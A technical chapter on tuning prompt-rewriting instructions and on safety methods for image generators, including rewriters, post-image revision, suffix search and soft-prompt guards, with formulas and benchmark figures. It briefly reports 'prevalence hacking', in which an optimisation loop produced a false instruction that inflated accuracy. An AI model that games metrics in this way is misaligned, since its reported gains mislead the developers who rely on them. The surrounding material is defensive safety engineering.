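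Results were erratic with batches of 5. In one comparison, the instruction from round 56 scored over 20 points higher on the validation set than the one from round 24, so stopping at round 24 would have left the developer with a much worse instruction. Batches of 10 gave a slightly smoother run, but batches larger than 10 lowered test accuracy.

The feedback suggests why. With 5 examples, the model sometimes had only one error to discuss and gave generic advice, or had no errors and gave none. With 10, it proposed specific changes. With 100, it produced long lists of problems that contradicted one another from round to round. For example, early feedback was that the answers needed more detailed working, and later feedback was that they were too long. Ding and colleagues caution that the best batch size depends on the task and the models, and that developers generally can't predict it.

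A batch also has to fit into the model's *context window*, the maximum amount of text it can take in at once. If the window holds $C$ tokens and an average example takes up $\ell$ tokens, the batch size $m$ must satisfy

$$m < \frac{C}{\ell}$$

In the algebra experiment, the window held 128,000 tokens. Each example took about 910 tokens (150 for the problem, 60 for its model solution and 700 for the language model's own reasoning), so at most about 140 examples could fit. In practice the limit was 110, since other material also needs room. The decline began well before that, after 50 examples, which took up roughly 45,000 tokens, or about a third of the window. Newer models accept more text and may use it better, but a batch that fits in the window may still not help.

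Examples for an image rewriter are much shorter. A user's prompt, a forbidden concept, a rewrite and three acceptable answers might come to 200 tokens, so a batch of 16 needs only about 3,200. The batch becomes long only if the developer adds the rewriter's reasoning or the finished images.

### Keeping a scored list of past instructions

The clearest evidence that history helps comes from OPRO, the method in *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023). At each step, a language model received three example problems and the 20 best instructions found so far, listed with their scores from worst to best. It wrote eight new instructions, and a program scored them on a fixed sample of training problems and updated the list. The default run had 200 steps.

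With Google's PaLM 2-L model, the best instruction scored 80.2% on school mathematics test problems, compared with 60.8% for the starting instruction and 71.8% for the well-known "Let's think step by step." With a different model, text-bison, the best instruction scored 68.5%, compared with 65.6% for the best existing instruction in the comparison. Yang and colleagues chose which instructions to report by their test accuracy, which inflates these scores a little.

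They also asked the model to write 50 instructions at once, giving it only the starting instruction and its score. None of the 50 beat the starting instruction on the training problems. The full method reached 76.3% on the test problems by its fifth step, after about 40 instructions. On a task about sports, writing the instructions all at once scored 80.0%, and the full method scored 84.5%.

In further tests, the model wrote worse new instructions when the list left out the scores. Listing the best instructions last worked better than listing them first or in random order, possibly because language models give more weight to text near the end. Including three example problems worked better than including none, and ten worked no better than three. When the researchers fixed the total number of instructions to evaluate, eight per step worked best overall among the values from 1 to 16.

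These results are relevant to ORES because its history includes no scores. This is close to the weaker condition in the OPRO test, although the instructions in that condition were still in order of quality. A language model can't reliably infer the quality of an instruction by reading it. On the mathematics problems, "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5%, and "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step" scored 49.4%, although it combines that instruction with the one that scored 71.8%. Adding scores to the ORES loop would therefore be an easy improvement to try first.

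History can also slow the loop. When Yang and colleagues started from a poor instruction, the list filled with poor versions, and the model needed extra steps to replace them.

### Sampling from the history

An unlimited history eventually becomes too long. A run of 200 steps with eight instructions per step produces 1,600 instructions, or 480,000 tokens at 300 tokens each. Keeping only the best 20 uses 6,000 tokens. Length is less of a problem in a shorter run, since 12 instructions of that length use only 3,600 tokens, but instructions often get longer as the loop proceeds.

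TextGrad has an option called "momentum", which shows the model earlier versions of the text it is revising. The name comes from neural network training, where momentum means averaging past gradients, but TextGrad just adds the earlier versions to the request. Ding and colleagues found that including more past instructions did not steadily improve results, and that going from 5 to 12 could reduce accuracy.

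Their alternative keeps every past instruction in storage but uses only a few at a time. The program first draws five from the whole history, favouring those with higher scores. If $s_i$ is the average validation score of instruction $i$ so far, the chance that it is the first one drawn is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\beta s_i}}{\sum_k e^{\beta s_k}}$$

The program tests all five instructions on a small new batch of validation questions, adds the results to their averages, and has the model revise whichever did best on that batch. An instruction that once scored well by luck gets a more realistic average as the program draws and tests it again. A second version of the method writes the new instruction one block of text at a time, switching among the five as it goes.

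The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the draw favours good scores, and its effect depends on the scale of those scores. If scores range from 0 to 1 and $\beta = 1$, an instruction with a score of 0.9 is only 1.35 times as likely to come first as one with 0.6. With $\beta = 10$, it is about 20 times as likely. A developer who copies the method should check that $\beta$ suits the scale of the scores, because a poor choice makes the draw either almost random or almost fixed.

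Across six benchmarks, the two versions of the method averaged 74.1% and 74.6%. Ordinary TextGrad averaged 72.4% when it returned to the best earlier instruction after every failed revision, and 73.0% when it always continued from the latest one. Ding and colleagues report gains of 1.7 and 2.2 points over the weaker baseline, but the gains over the stronger one are 1.2 and 1.6 points. Adding the method to two other optimisers improved their averages by about one point, though one of the optimisers got worse on algebra.

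Sampling uses testing instead of reading, which changes how much compute an image system needs. Trying five instructions on 20 prompts each produces 100 rewrites per step. This takes little compute if a program judges the rewritten text, but a lot if the generator has to produce 100 images.

The history can also include how the model's answers have changed, as well as the instructions. *STEVE* tested one such method, REVOLVE, which beat TextGrad in 26 of 30 comparisons, tied in one and lost in three. The test sets had at most 100 questions, so many of the individual differences are uncertain, but the results favor REVOLVE fairly consistently.

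### How much the examples teach

All these methods assume that the model learns something from the examples in the batch. Melcer and colleagues tested this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on three sets of difficult questions: science, logic puzzles about liars, and arithmetic with invented operators. Each run had ten revisions with batches of 3. In some runs, the feedback compared the model's output with a deliberately incorrect answer.

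Wrong answers did not significantly lower accuracy on any of the three sets, though they should have steered the instruction in the wrong direction if the feedback behaved like a gradient. Leaving out the answers lowered accuracy on the logic puzzles, but only when the loop accepted every revision without checking it. Replacing TextGrad's chain of requests with a single request for a new instruction also made a significant difference only on those puzzles.

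Their explanation is that the loop mostly finds general advice, such as to reason in steps or keep the answer short, and rarely learns anything from a particular question. This fits the ORES results, where most of the gain came from the first draft, written before the model had received any training examples. It also fits another of their experiments, in which 100 revisions did no better on the training questions than the first ten.

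Results varied a lot between runs, and most comparisons could reliably detect only large differences, so the tests can't rule out smaller effects. Runs that checked revisions on a validation set had just five trials per condition, which gave a 12% chance of detecting even an effect that statisticians call large. All the runs used the same language model.

Image rewriting may also depend more on its examples than arithmetic does, because they show the operator's policy, which the language model can't infer on its own. A developer can test this by repeating the experiment, running the loop once with the correct answers and once with the answers shuffled among the prompts. If the two resulting instructions perform equally well on new prompts, the examples contribute little, and a larger batch is unlikely to help.

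Melcer and colleagues also traced the origin of one unusually successful instruction. In the logic puzzles, "unknown" was sometimes the right answer, but the model gave it too often. The loop produced a false instruction that the puzzles always have a definite answer, which raised accuracy because "unknown" was seldom correct. The researchers call this *prevalence hacking*.

An image rewriter trained without harmless prompts could learn the same kind of rule, such as "always replace the main subject", and a larger batch of similar prompts would not reveal the problem.

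### Verifying a revision before accepting it

The *STEVE* method, which revises only from failures, adds an explicit test for harm done elsewhere. At each step it takes four examples that the current instruction gets wrong, and the model writes three candidate replacements. The program tries each candidate on those four examples and on 20 others from a pool that the original instruction handled correctly. It then calculates

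$$\text{score} = I - \lambda_t \max(0, R), \qquad \lambda_t = 1.5 + 0.1\,t$$

Here $I$ is the improvement on the four failures, $R$ is the loss of accuracy on the 20 preserved examples, and $t$ is the number of steps so far. The program accepts the best candidate if its score is above zero, and otherwise keeps the current instruction. At the end, it chooses among all the versions using a separate validation set.

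A candidate that fixes one of the four failures has $I = 0.25$. If it breaks three of the 20 preserved examples, then $R = 0.15$, and its score at the first step is $0.25 - 1.5 \times 0.15 = 0.025$, so the program accepts it. By the twelfth step $\lambda_t$ has risen to 2.6, and the program would reject the candidate even if it broke only two examples.

The early setting is far too lenient for an image service. If three of 20 examples broke, the service would spoil 15% of the requests that previously worked in order to repair a quarter of a small group of failures. The operator could use a larger $\lambda_t$, but a fixed limit on damage to harmless requests is easier to understand and defend.

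Removing the check lowered accuracy by 2.1 points on school mathematics, 1.7 on general-knowledge questions and 3.5 on counting. In a separate example without the check, accuracy rose from 74.1% to 88.9% and then fell to 73.2% after 12 steps, by which time the instruction was over 1,000 tokens long. With the newer models GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, the complete method beat TextGrad by 8 and 10 points on two hard reasoning tasks, but by half a point or less on mathematics and programming.

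The best number of preserved examples is less certain. Accuracy on the counting task was 92.0% with 5, 95.7% with 20 and 91.0% with 40. There is no obvious reason why 40 should be worse than 20, and with 100 test questions, differences this large could easily be noise. A small sample can also miss damage. If a revision breaks 5% of harmless prompts, a sample of 20 will include none of the broken ones about 36% of the time.

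The case for verification looks weaker in other experiments. Melcer and colleagues found no significant benefit from checking a single candidate against a validation set, but they did find one from choosing the best of five. That benefit seemed to come mainly from having more candidates rather than from blocking bad ones. Ding and colleagues found that always returning to the best instruction so far kept TextGrad in a narrow region of possible instructions, where it stopped finding better ones.

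These findings are compatible if the developer treats the search and the live service separately. During the search, the model can continue from an instruction that is slightly worse than the best, because that sometimes leads to a better one. The live service should use only an instruction that has passed the checks.

The studies also disagree about overfitting, in which an instruction improves on its training examples but gets worse on new ones. Yang and colleagues often found training accuracy 5 to 20 points above test accuracy, although the two generally rose and fell together. *STEVE* found a steep decline, while Melcer and colleagues found none in 100 revisions. The *STEVE* runs revised only from failures, and most used the older GPT-3.5 to follow the revised instruction, so rules for special cases may have accumulated faster and done more damage. Nobody has tested this explanation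 directly, so a developer should watch for overfitting with any model.

### A procedure to start from

The values below are reasonable starting points for a rewriter's instruction. Only the small number of passes has any support from image safety, and that support comes from a single ORES experiment. The other values are inferences from text tasks or from the arithmetic above.

| Setting | Starting value | Basis |
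|---|---|---|
| Batch | 16 examples, including 4 harmless ones | The arithmetic above; Ding and colleagues did best with 10 on algebra |
| History | The 5 best versions with their scores, best last | Yang and colleagues for scores and order; Ding and colleagues for the number |
| Candidates per step | 3 to 5 | *STEVE* used 3; Melcer and colleagues found a benefit with 5 |
| Length of run | 2 passes through the examples, at most 12 steps | ORES for the passes; *STEVE* and Yuksekgonul and colleagues used 12 steps |

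Before starting, the developer sets aside two groups of prompts that the model never sees during revision, one for choosing between versions and one for a single final test. Each group should have at least 100 prompts that tend to produce the forbidden concept and 100 harmless ones, including borderline cases such as the bowl of grapes. The developer scores every version on its avoidance rate for the risky prompts and its fidelity for both kinds. A simple first measure of fidelity is the share of harmless prompts that the rewriter leaves unchanged.

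At each step, the rewriter processes the batch, and the model receives the cases that went wrong, which should include both harmless prompts that the rewriter changed and forbidden concepts that it missed. The model writes its candidates, and a program tries them on the same batch and on 20 harmless prompts from the training set. Checking the text is enough to discard poor candidates. The best remaining candidate should then be tested with the image generator on the first held-out group, because a rewrite that reads well can still produce a forbidden picture.

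To compare a new version with the current one, the developer runs both on the same prompts with the same random seeds. Let $F$ be the number of risky prompts that the new version fixes and $B$ the number that it breaks. A standard statistic for such paired results is

$$z = \frac{F-B}{\sqrt{F+B}}$$

Values above 2 are unlikely to arise by chance in a single comparison. If the new version fixes 14 prompts and breaks 4, $z$ is about 2.4, and the new version should replace the current one if fidelity holds up. If it fixes 7 and breaks 4, $z$ is 0.9, and the current version should stay in service, though the search can continue from the new one. Over ten comparisons, the chance that $z$ exceeds 2 at least once by luck alone is about one in five, so the final test needs prompts that were not used to make the choice.

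The fidelity condition should be a limit that no gain in avoidance can offset. An operator might allow the rewriter to alter at most 2 of the 100 harmless prompts, and return to the previous version whenever a new one exceeds that limit. Even if the rewriter alters none of the 100, its true rate of altering harmless prompts could still be as high as 3%. If three steps in a row produce no acceptable version, the developer can restart from another high-scoring version in the history, and stop if that fails too.

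The clearest sign of overfitting is a score that rises on the training examples while it falls on the held-out prompts. Overfitting often shows up earlier in the instruction's wording. In the *STEVE* experiments, an instruction for answering general yes-or-no questions gained a definition of a "project" that covered TV shows, films, specials and spin-offs, evidently because of one question about someone's career. It also told the model to consult several reliable sources, which the model could not do. In an image rewriter, the equivalent would be a rule about umbrella pines, or a list of drinks, in an instruction that has to work for any forbidden concept. If an instruction doubles in length without clearly improving results on new prompts, it has probably started to pick up such rules, and the developer should go back to the last short version that passed both checks.

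## Revising a single request after seeing the image

The rewriter applies even a well-tested learned instruction before there is an image to check. The alternative is to generate the image first, inspect it, and change the prompt only if something is wrong.

### Where the text misleads

Some prompts, like "Japanese body", look harmless but still produce forbidden pictures. Zhao and colleagues mention "zombie" and "Dita Von Teese", the name of a burlesque performer. Neither contains an objectionable word, but generators often associate them with gore and nudity, which the text alone doesn't reveal.

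An unsafe prompt can also produce a harmless image, because generators often fail to draw the offending part. Lee and colleagues ran three unprotected generators on CoProV2, a set of prompts that all describe something unsafe, and automatic judges flagged only about half of the images. A rewriter that reads only the text would change every one of these prompts, including those whose images were harmless.

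### POSI, the text-only forerunner

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Prompt Optimizer for Safe Text-to-Image Generation*, trained a language model called POSI to rewrite unsafe prompts. They wrote a few rewrites by hand and had GPT-3.5 Turbo imitate them for 3,561 prompts from I2P, a public collection of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. After fine-tuning a model with 7 billion parameters on these pairs, they improved it with reinforcement learning. The model rewrote prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew the results, and each result earned a reward. Apart from a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, the reward was

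$$5\,\bigl[1 - f_{\text{Q16}}(i')\bigr] + \min\bigl(0.31,\ f_{\text{CLIP}}(p_0, i')\bigr)$$

Here $p_0$ is the user's original prompt and $i'$ is the image generated from the rewritten prompt. Q16 is a classifier that outputs a confidence, from 0 to 1, that an image is inappropriate. The CLIP model scores how well an image matches a text.

The safety term can reach 5 and the fidelity term only 0.31, so lowering Q16's confidence by 0.07 raises the safety term by more than the fidelity term's maximum. Wu and colleagues capped fidelity because higher values made training unstable and weakened the safety effect.

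On 300 test prompts, the share of inappropriate images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 fell from 49% to 38% after fine-tuning and to 24% after reinforcement learning. An image counted as inappropriate if either Q16 or NudeNet, a nudity detector, flagged it. The NudeNet settings covered bare armpits and bellies. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that making images safer conflicts with keeping them consistent with the user's text.

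POSI uses images only during training. Its training prompts were all unsafe, so it had little chance to learn when to leave a prompt alone. When Lee and colleagues gave it 3,000 captions of everyday photographs from the public COCO dataset, it changed 74% of them.

### Generate, inspect, revise or keep

*Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* gives the rewriter the picture as well as the prompt. The method, IPR for short, starts by drawing an image $i_0$ from the user's prompt $p_0$. In each later round $t$, the rewriter $\pi$ receives all the prompts and images so far and produces an answer:

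$$p_t \sim \pi\bigl(\{(p_k, i_k)\}_{k=0}^{t-1}\bigr)$$

The rewriter returns either a new prompt, which the generator uses to draw the next image, or the word "keep", which ends the loop and releases the latest image. If the first image already shows clothed bathers, the rewriter can keep it, and the user's prompt stays unchanged.

The loop also ends after a maximum number of rounds, $T_{\max}$, in which case the published algorithm returns the last image without inspecting it. With $T_{\max}=1$, the rewriter inspects only the original image, and if it revises the prompt, the user receives the new image unchecked. An operator who adopts the method should add a final check.

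Training such a rewriter requires examples that include images. IPR's dataset, ToxiClean-IT, starts from 3,390 I2P prompts. Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated an image from each prompt, and GPT-4.1 looked at both and answered with "keep" or a safer prompt. GPT-4.1's instructions included examples such as changing "a cat with a gun on the table" to a cat with a toy water gun.

The labelling instructions are unclear about the most useful case, an unsafe prompt that happens to produce a safe picture. GPT-4.1 is supposed to answer "keep" only if both the prompt and the image are absolutely safe, but also to modify the prompt only if the image is unsafe. All the prompts also come from a collection of risky ones. These two problems may explain why IPR left only 54.9% of the COCO captions unchanged in the test by Lee and colleagues. That is about twice POSI's share, but IPR would still revise nearly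 half of ordinary requests and draw at least one extra image for each.

### Training without history

The formula above uses the whole history, but the rewriter that the researchers trained does not. It receives only the original prompt and the latest image:

$$p_t \sim \pi(p_0,\, i_{t-1})$$

It doesn't even receive the revised prompt that produced that image.

Training on complete sequences would take more computation because it would mean drawing and scoring a new image at every round of every practice run. The researchers also wanted to use GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same input and reinforces the better ones. It works on single answers, whereas a sequence with history contains several decisions that depend on one another.

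Their solution starts from a reward for an image,

$$R(p_0, i) = 1 - f_{\text{Q16}}(i) + \beta\, f_{\text{CLIP}}(p_0, i)$$

where $\beta$ sets the weight of fidelity. The aim is a high reward for the final image $i_T$. The improvement from the first image to the last is the sum of the improvements in each round:

$$R(p_0, i_T) - R(p_0, i_0) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \bigl[R(p_0, i_{t+1}) - R(p_0, i_t)\bigr]$$

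The rewriter has no influence on the first image, so training can reward each revision for its own improvement. With a small bonus $\alpha$ for stopping, the reward for one decision is

$$R(p_0, i') - R(p_0, i) + \alpha\,\mathbb{1}[\text{keep}]$$

If the rewriter keeps the image, it receives a reward of $\alpha$, which the researchers set to 0.3. It therefore learns to revise only when the expected reward for revising is above 0.3. If we ignore fidelity, an image with a Q16 confidence of 0.9 is worth revising if the revision would lower it to 0.2, but an image at 0.25 is not, because its confidence can fall by at most 0.25. The rewriter should also keep an image at 0.55 if the best revision would only reach 0.3, even though Q16 rates that image as more likely inappropriate than not.

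The setting has a large effect. After three rounds, 16% of images were inappropriate with $\alpha=0.1$, 13% with 0.3 and 29% with 0.5.

According to the researchers, training on single decisions leads to the same best rewriter as training on whole sequences, provided the training images cover the kinds the rewriter will see later. They add that this does not generally hold for a rewriter with history. Their training images all came from unrevised prompts in ToxiClean-IT, so the rewriter trained on first attempts but later has to judge second and third ones. They report that this was good enough in practice.

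The researchers concede that a rewriter without history can't learn from earlier attempts how the generator behaves, and may miss the best overall solution in complex cases. Suppose a generator keeps producing naked bathers even when the prompt mentions costumes. A rewriter with a record of two such failures could try moving the bathers behind a row of beach huts, whereas one without that record may propose costumes a third time. The researchers did not train a version with history for comparison, so the size of this loss is unknown, and the evidence on scored histories in instruction learning can't be used to estimate it.

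### What the extra rounds achieved

The main test used 300 I2P prompts, 50 from each of six categories, with Stable Diffusion 1.4. The rewriter was a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, and training took about two and a half hours on one GPU. The table gives the share of inappropriate images, which was 49% with no rewriter.

| Rewriter | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
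|---|---|---|
| POSI | 38% | 24% |
| IPR, one round | 35% | 18% |
| IPR, two rounds | 33% | 15% |
| IPR, three rounds | 31% | 13% |

Because IPR also had a newer base model than POSI and learned from GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the gap between POSI and one round of IPR can't be attributed to looking at the image alone. Comparing one round of IPR with three is cleaner because only the number of rounds changes, and it shows a reduction of 4 points after supervised training and 5 after reinforcement learning. However, each configuration was trained only once, and a different judge, not used in training, found much smaller differences: 13% for POSI, 14% for one round of IPR and 11% for three.

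The extra rounds also made the images match the original prompt less closely. The match, as scored by the BLIP model, was 0.230 for POSI, 0.233 for one round of IPR and 0.212 for three rounds.

A larger rewriter, with 7 billion parameters, produced slightly more inappropriate images after three rounds (16%, compared with 13% for the small model), but its BLIP score was 0.239. It also stopped on its own far more often, choosing "keep" within three rounds for 89% of requests, compared with 15% for the small model. The small model therefore reached the three-round limit on 85% of requests and released images that it had not inspected.

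These figures also give the cost. If $K_t$ is the share of requests that have ended with "keep" by round $t$, the average number of images per request is

$$1 + \sum_{t=1}^{3} (1 - K_t)$$

This comes to about 3.7 images for the small model and about 2.0 for the larger one. The larger rewriter takes longer to run but needs almost two fewer images for each risky request.

### Screening first, or editing as little as possible

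VALOR, the system from Zhao and colleagues, screens prompts for blocked words, similarity to a list of unsafe phrases, and combinations that are objectionable only together, such as pole dancing and a session of congress. In one test on such combinations, rewriting every prompt without screening gave 97.3% safe images, and the full system gave 96.8%. Screening therefore did not make the images safer, but it reduced the share of harmless prompts that the system treated as unsafe from 100% to 6.5%. VALOR left 92.4% of the COCO captions unchanged.

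VALOR redraws a failed image once, adding its phrase about artistic style to the prompt. This is a weak form of revision because the phrase is the same no matter what went wrong.

SPOT, from Lee and colleagues, treats the amount of change as something to ration. Its starting point is a simple inequality. Suppose a generator produces a harmful image from a given prompt with probability $u$, and the operator will tolerate only $\tau$. The *total variation* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event. Any safeguard that meets the target must change the distribution of images by at least

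$$\text{TV} \ge u - \tau$$

If a prompt produces a harmful image 60% of the time and the tolerance is 5%, that rate must fall by at least 55 percentage points. A prompt already within the tolerance needs no reduction, so the sensible policy is to change risky prompts only as much as necessary and leave the others unchanged.

To apply it, a language model proposes 16 rewrites, and a program scores each candidate $c'$ for the original prompt $c$, with lower scores better:

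$$J(c') = d(c, c') + 20\,\max\bigl(0,\ \hat u(c') - 0.05\bigr)$$

The distance $d$ is the angle between the embeddings of the two prompts, in radians. To estimate the risk $\hat u$, SPOT asks the language model to label the candidate "safe" or "unsafe" and reads the probability of each label. A rewrite at distance 0.3 with a risk of 0.10 scores 1.3, while one at distance 0.8 with a risk of 0.04 scores 0.8. SPOT selects the second because it has the lower score. The search repeats from the selected rewrite up to three times, and the generator then draws an image, which a separate vision-language model must rate at or below the same threshold. If the image fails, SPOT starts again from the user's prompt.

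With Stable Diffusion 1.5, SPOT took 0.38 seconds per prompt when it ranked the text first, compared with 1.93 seconds when the image checker scored every candidate. SPOT needed 1.78 attempts on average. For 3.6% of prompts, no attempt passed and SPOT returned the last image anyway. An operator should change this to a refusal.

The original prompt is always among the candidates, at distance zero. This is how SPOT left 97.7% of the COCO captions unchanged, but it weakens the method against harmless-looking prompts. If the language model rates the original prompt as safe, SPOT selects it on every attempt, so getting a better image from the same wording depends on chance. SPOT also rewrites a prompt that looks unsafe before generating any image, so it can't check whether the original prompt would have produced an acceptable one.

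Some edits change a prompt's meaning considerably. SPOT's instructions require a bright, cheerful scene suitable for very young children, even if the original mood is lost. It turned a garbled version of a prompt about xenophobic graffiti defacing a wall into a mural celebrating diversity. The image checker must reject anything not clearly safe for toddlers, and its instructions name COCO-style pictures as an example of safe content. The 97.7% figure was therefore measured on material the system was told to accept. A test on crime-novel covers or war photographs would probably give a much lower figure.

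### Searching for a suffix

*DiSCO* (Zhang, Alfarra and colleagues, 2026) leaves the user's words unchanged and adds text to the end of the prompt. It needs no access to the generator's internals and runs only when a judge has flagged the first image.

The operator first collects 25 safe and 25 unsafe images from the generator itself, with human labels. When a request fails, a language model proposes ways to continue the prompt by one token. The generator draws a rough image for each, and CLIP converts it into an embedding $\phi$. If $S$ and $U$ are eight images drawn at random from each collection, the score of a trial image $\hat x$ is

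$$J = \tfrac12\,\underset{x\in S}{\text{mean}}\,\cos\bigl(\phi(\hat x),\phi(x)\bigr) - \tfrac12\,\underset{x\in U}{\text{mean}}\,\cos\bigl(\phi(\hat x),\phi(x)\bigr)$$

The program keeps the four best continuations, extends each by another token, and repeats until the suffix has 12 tokens. For one attack prompt about a snowy statue, the suffix included "winter, snowy landscape". Unlike the trained version of IPR, DiSCO builds on earlier attempts at the same request, because each step starts from the most successful suffixes so far.

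Zhang and colleagues tested it with prompts from four published attacks, all meant to produce nudity. They used four generators without other safeguards and four protected versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4. The average attack success rate fell from 32.9% to 18.8%. On unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4, it fell from 67.1% to 46.2%. The best result, from 12.7% to 4.0%, came on a version whose developers had already edited the weights to remove nudity.

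Much of this improvement doesn't require a search. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues took 340 prompts whose first image was unsafe. After DiSCO's search, 63.1% still gave an unsafe image, compared with 73.2% after adding a random suffix without a search. Adding random text and generating one new image therefore repaired 27% of the prompts, almost three-quarters as many as the 37% that the full search repaired.

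The same test showed that the safe examples contribute little. Scoring by similarity to the safe images alone left 73.0% unsafe, the same as random text, while scoring by distance from the unsafe images alone left 63.8%.

The search is expensive. The first step extends one prompt in four ways. Each of the other 11 steps extends four prompts in four ways, or 16 trial images per step:

$$4 + 11 \times 16 = 180 \text{ trial images}$$

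Repairing one request takes 180 trial images at four denoising steps each, or 720 steps in total. An ordinary image took 50 steps in the tests with Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the search uses as many steps as about 14 ordinary images. It took about 26 times as long as an ordinary image, 72 seconds compared with 2.8, partly because the system also scores the trial images and proposes new tokens. Rough trials save no steps with a version of Flux that already needs only a few per image, and the search there took about 190 times as long as generating one image.

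Using more trial images reduced the share of unsafe images. The share was 67.6% with 60 trial images, 63.1% with 180, and 57.9% with 252. The 252-image setting extended the suffix to 32 tokens and kept only two candidates at a time.

Keeping the original prompt intact preserves the user's meaning fairly well, but the suffix sometimes introduces subjects that are common in the training data and dominate the image. Zhang and colleagues give the cartoon Minions as an example. If the operator also forbids copyrighted characters, such a repair replaces one forbidden concept with another, and a judge that checks only for nudity will approve it.

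### When to revise, reuse or refuse

The methods differ widely in how many images they need and how often they disturb harmless requests.

| Method | Images for a risky request | COCO captions left unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| POSI | 1 | 25.9% |
| VALOR | 1, or 2 if the first fails | 92.4% |
| IPR, up to three rounds | 2.0 to 3.7 on average, depending on the rewriter | 54.9% |
| SPOT | 1.8 on average | 97.7% |
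| DiSCO | 2 full images and 180 rough ones | Not measured; it acts only on flagged images |

A reusable instruction should handle recurring failures that a reader could predict from the prompt, such as champagne at celebrations. It adds one call to a language model and no extra images. In VALOR's tests, the checks and rewriting took between 0.6 and 2.5 seconds per prompt. Correcting the instruction also helps every later user, whereas a repaired prompt helps only later users who type the same words, and only if the operator stores it.

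Revising single requests suits the failures that remain, especially those that depend on how the particular generator behaves. The processor time it adds rises with the number of failures. At DiSCO's measured speeds, a service that runs Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 100,000 requests a day needs about 77 hours of processor time for ordinary generation. If 1% of images fail, searching for a suffix each time adds 20 hours, which a careful operator might accept. If 10% fail, it adds 200 hours, and the money would be much better spent on improving the instruction. Users can also raise the operator's costs by deliberately submitting prompts that trigger the search, so the operator should limit searches per user.

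It makes sense to start with repairs that take little compute. Revising the request once after seeing the image, or even adding a few harmless words and generating again, will fix a fair share of failures. The operator can then reserve a long search for requests that still fail. A judge should inspect every image before release, including the last one generated.

Refusing a request is better than rewriting it when the forbidden concept is the point of the request. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases a rewriter can't both preserve the meaning and meet the safety target. Someone who asks for a picture of xenophobic graffiti, perhaps to illustrate a news article, has no use for a cheerful mural, and after a refusal they at least know what happened. Many attack prompts are strings of garbled words that contain no legitimate request, so refusing them doesn't hurt honest users.

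Every method that learns from the image has to create the image first. This hardly matters for a naked bather in an oil painting, since the operator can delete the file. But creating a sexual image of a child is itself harmful and may be a crime even if no user receives it, so a check on the prompt has to stop such a request before the first denoising step.

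## Steering the image while it forms

The generator's operator can also intervene before the image is complete by changing the prompt partway through generation, adding learned vectors alongside it, or correcting the network's predictions at each denoising step.

### Changing the prompt partway through

ORES uses the user's prompt for the first two of its 20 denoising steps, then switches to the safe rewrite, to preserve the composition. If it used the rewrite from the start, a few different words could move the figures, the horizon and the light, even with the same starting noise, and the user would get a safe picture of a different scene.

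The method works because large shapes settle before small ones. In the early steps the image is almost entirely noise, which hides fine detail. A large feature, such as a dark sea below a pale sky, covers many pixels, and averaging over $N$ pixels reduces independent noise by a factor of $\sqrt N$. Averaged over a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, the noise is 32 times weaker than in a single pixel, so the patch's overall brightness becomes clear long before a button or an eyelash does. Later steps mostly add detail to the broad shapes already in the image.

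In the image of the bathers, the first two steps might place pale figures against the sand with a band of sea behind them. The rewritten prompt then determines what the figures wear.

Ni and colleagues also ran their system without the switch, using the rewrite from the first step.

| Prompts used | Avoidance rate, BLIP-2 | Similarity to the original image |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite for all 20 steps | 84.7% | 0.507 |
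| Original for 2 steps, then rewrite | 85.6% | 0.593 |

The avoidance rates differ by fewer than five images in 500, which could easily be chance. Similarity to the picture from the user's own prompt is 17% higher with the switch. For the everyday concepts in that test, the switch improved fidelity without measurably reducing safety.

If the switch comes too late, the forbidden concept is already part of the picture. Suppose the sampler follows the original prompt for ten of the 20 steps and starts to draw naked bathers. The remaining steps can still change texture and colour, but small corrections to an image that already has bare shoulders and legs are unlikely to produce convincing swimming costumes.

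The right time to turn on the guidance depends on the sampler. Waiting two steps uses up a tenth of a 20-step run but half of a four-step run, by which time much of the picture may have settled. An operator can test several starting points on the same prompts and random seeds, and keep the latest one that doesn't lower the avoidance rate.

For some concepts, the rewrite should apply from the start. SpongeBob is largely a yellow rectangle, which is the kind of feature the first steps establish. A rewrite applied at step three may have to turn that rectangle into something else, and the result may still look like SpongeBob.

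### Learning a vector for each kind of harm

Developers find the vectors in a soft prompt by gradient descent. They run the generator on training examples and repeatedly adjust the numbers in the vectors to reduce the error, while keeping the generator's weights fixed. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, each vector has 768 numbers.

In *PromptGuard*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained separate vectors for sexual, violent, political and disturbing content. The system attaches all four to the end of every prompt, including harmless ones.

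Each unsafe training example has a prompt and two images. The unprotected generator made the first image from the prompt. The researchers then made a safer version with SDEdit, which adds noise to an image and denoises it under a new prompt. For sexual images, the new prompt was always "Fully dressed person, safe for work." For the other categories, GPT-4o wrote a safe version of the original prompt. Harmless examples have one image each and cover animals, food, people, landscapes, vehicles and homes.

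For a harmless example, the loss is the generator's ordinary error in predicting noise, with the new vector attached to the prompt:

$$L_{\text{harmless}} = \|\epsilon(x_t, c) - \epsilon\|^2$$

For an unsafe example, the loss treats the two images in opposite ways:

$$L_{\text{unsafe}} = (1-\lambda)\,\|\epsilon(x_t^{\text{safe}}, c) - \epsilon^{\text{safe}}\|^2 \;-\; \lambda\,\|\epsilon(x_t^{\text{org}}, c) - \epsilon^{\text{org}}\|^2$$

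Here $c$ includes the learned vector, and the labels mark the safer image and the original, unsafe one. (The paper prints plain differences where these formulas have squared distances, the usual measure of such errors.) The first term lowers the loss as the network gets better at recovering the safer image, and the second lowers it as the network gets worse at recovering the unsafe one. A larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on the second term.

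Across prompts from all four categories, PromptGuard reduced the average share of unsafe images from 39.21% to 5.84%. For sexual prompts, the share fell from 71.17% to 1.50%, and for political prompts, from 36.17% to 12.17%. For harmless prompts, the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its text, fell only slightly, from 26.52 to 25.96.

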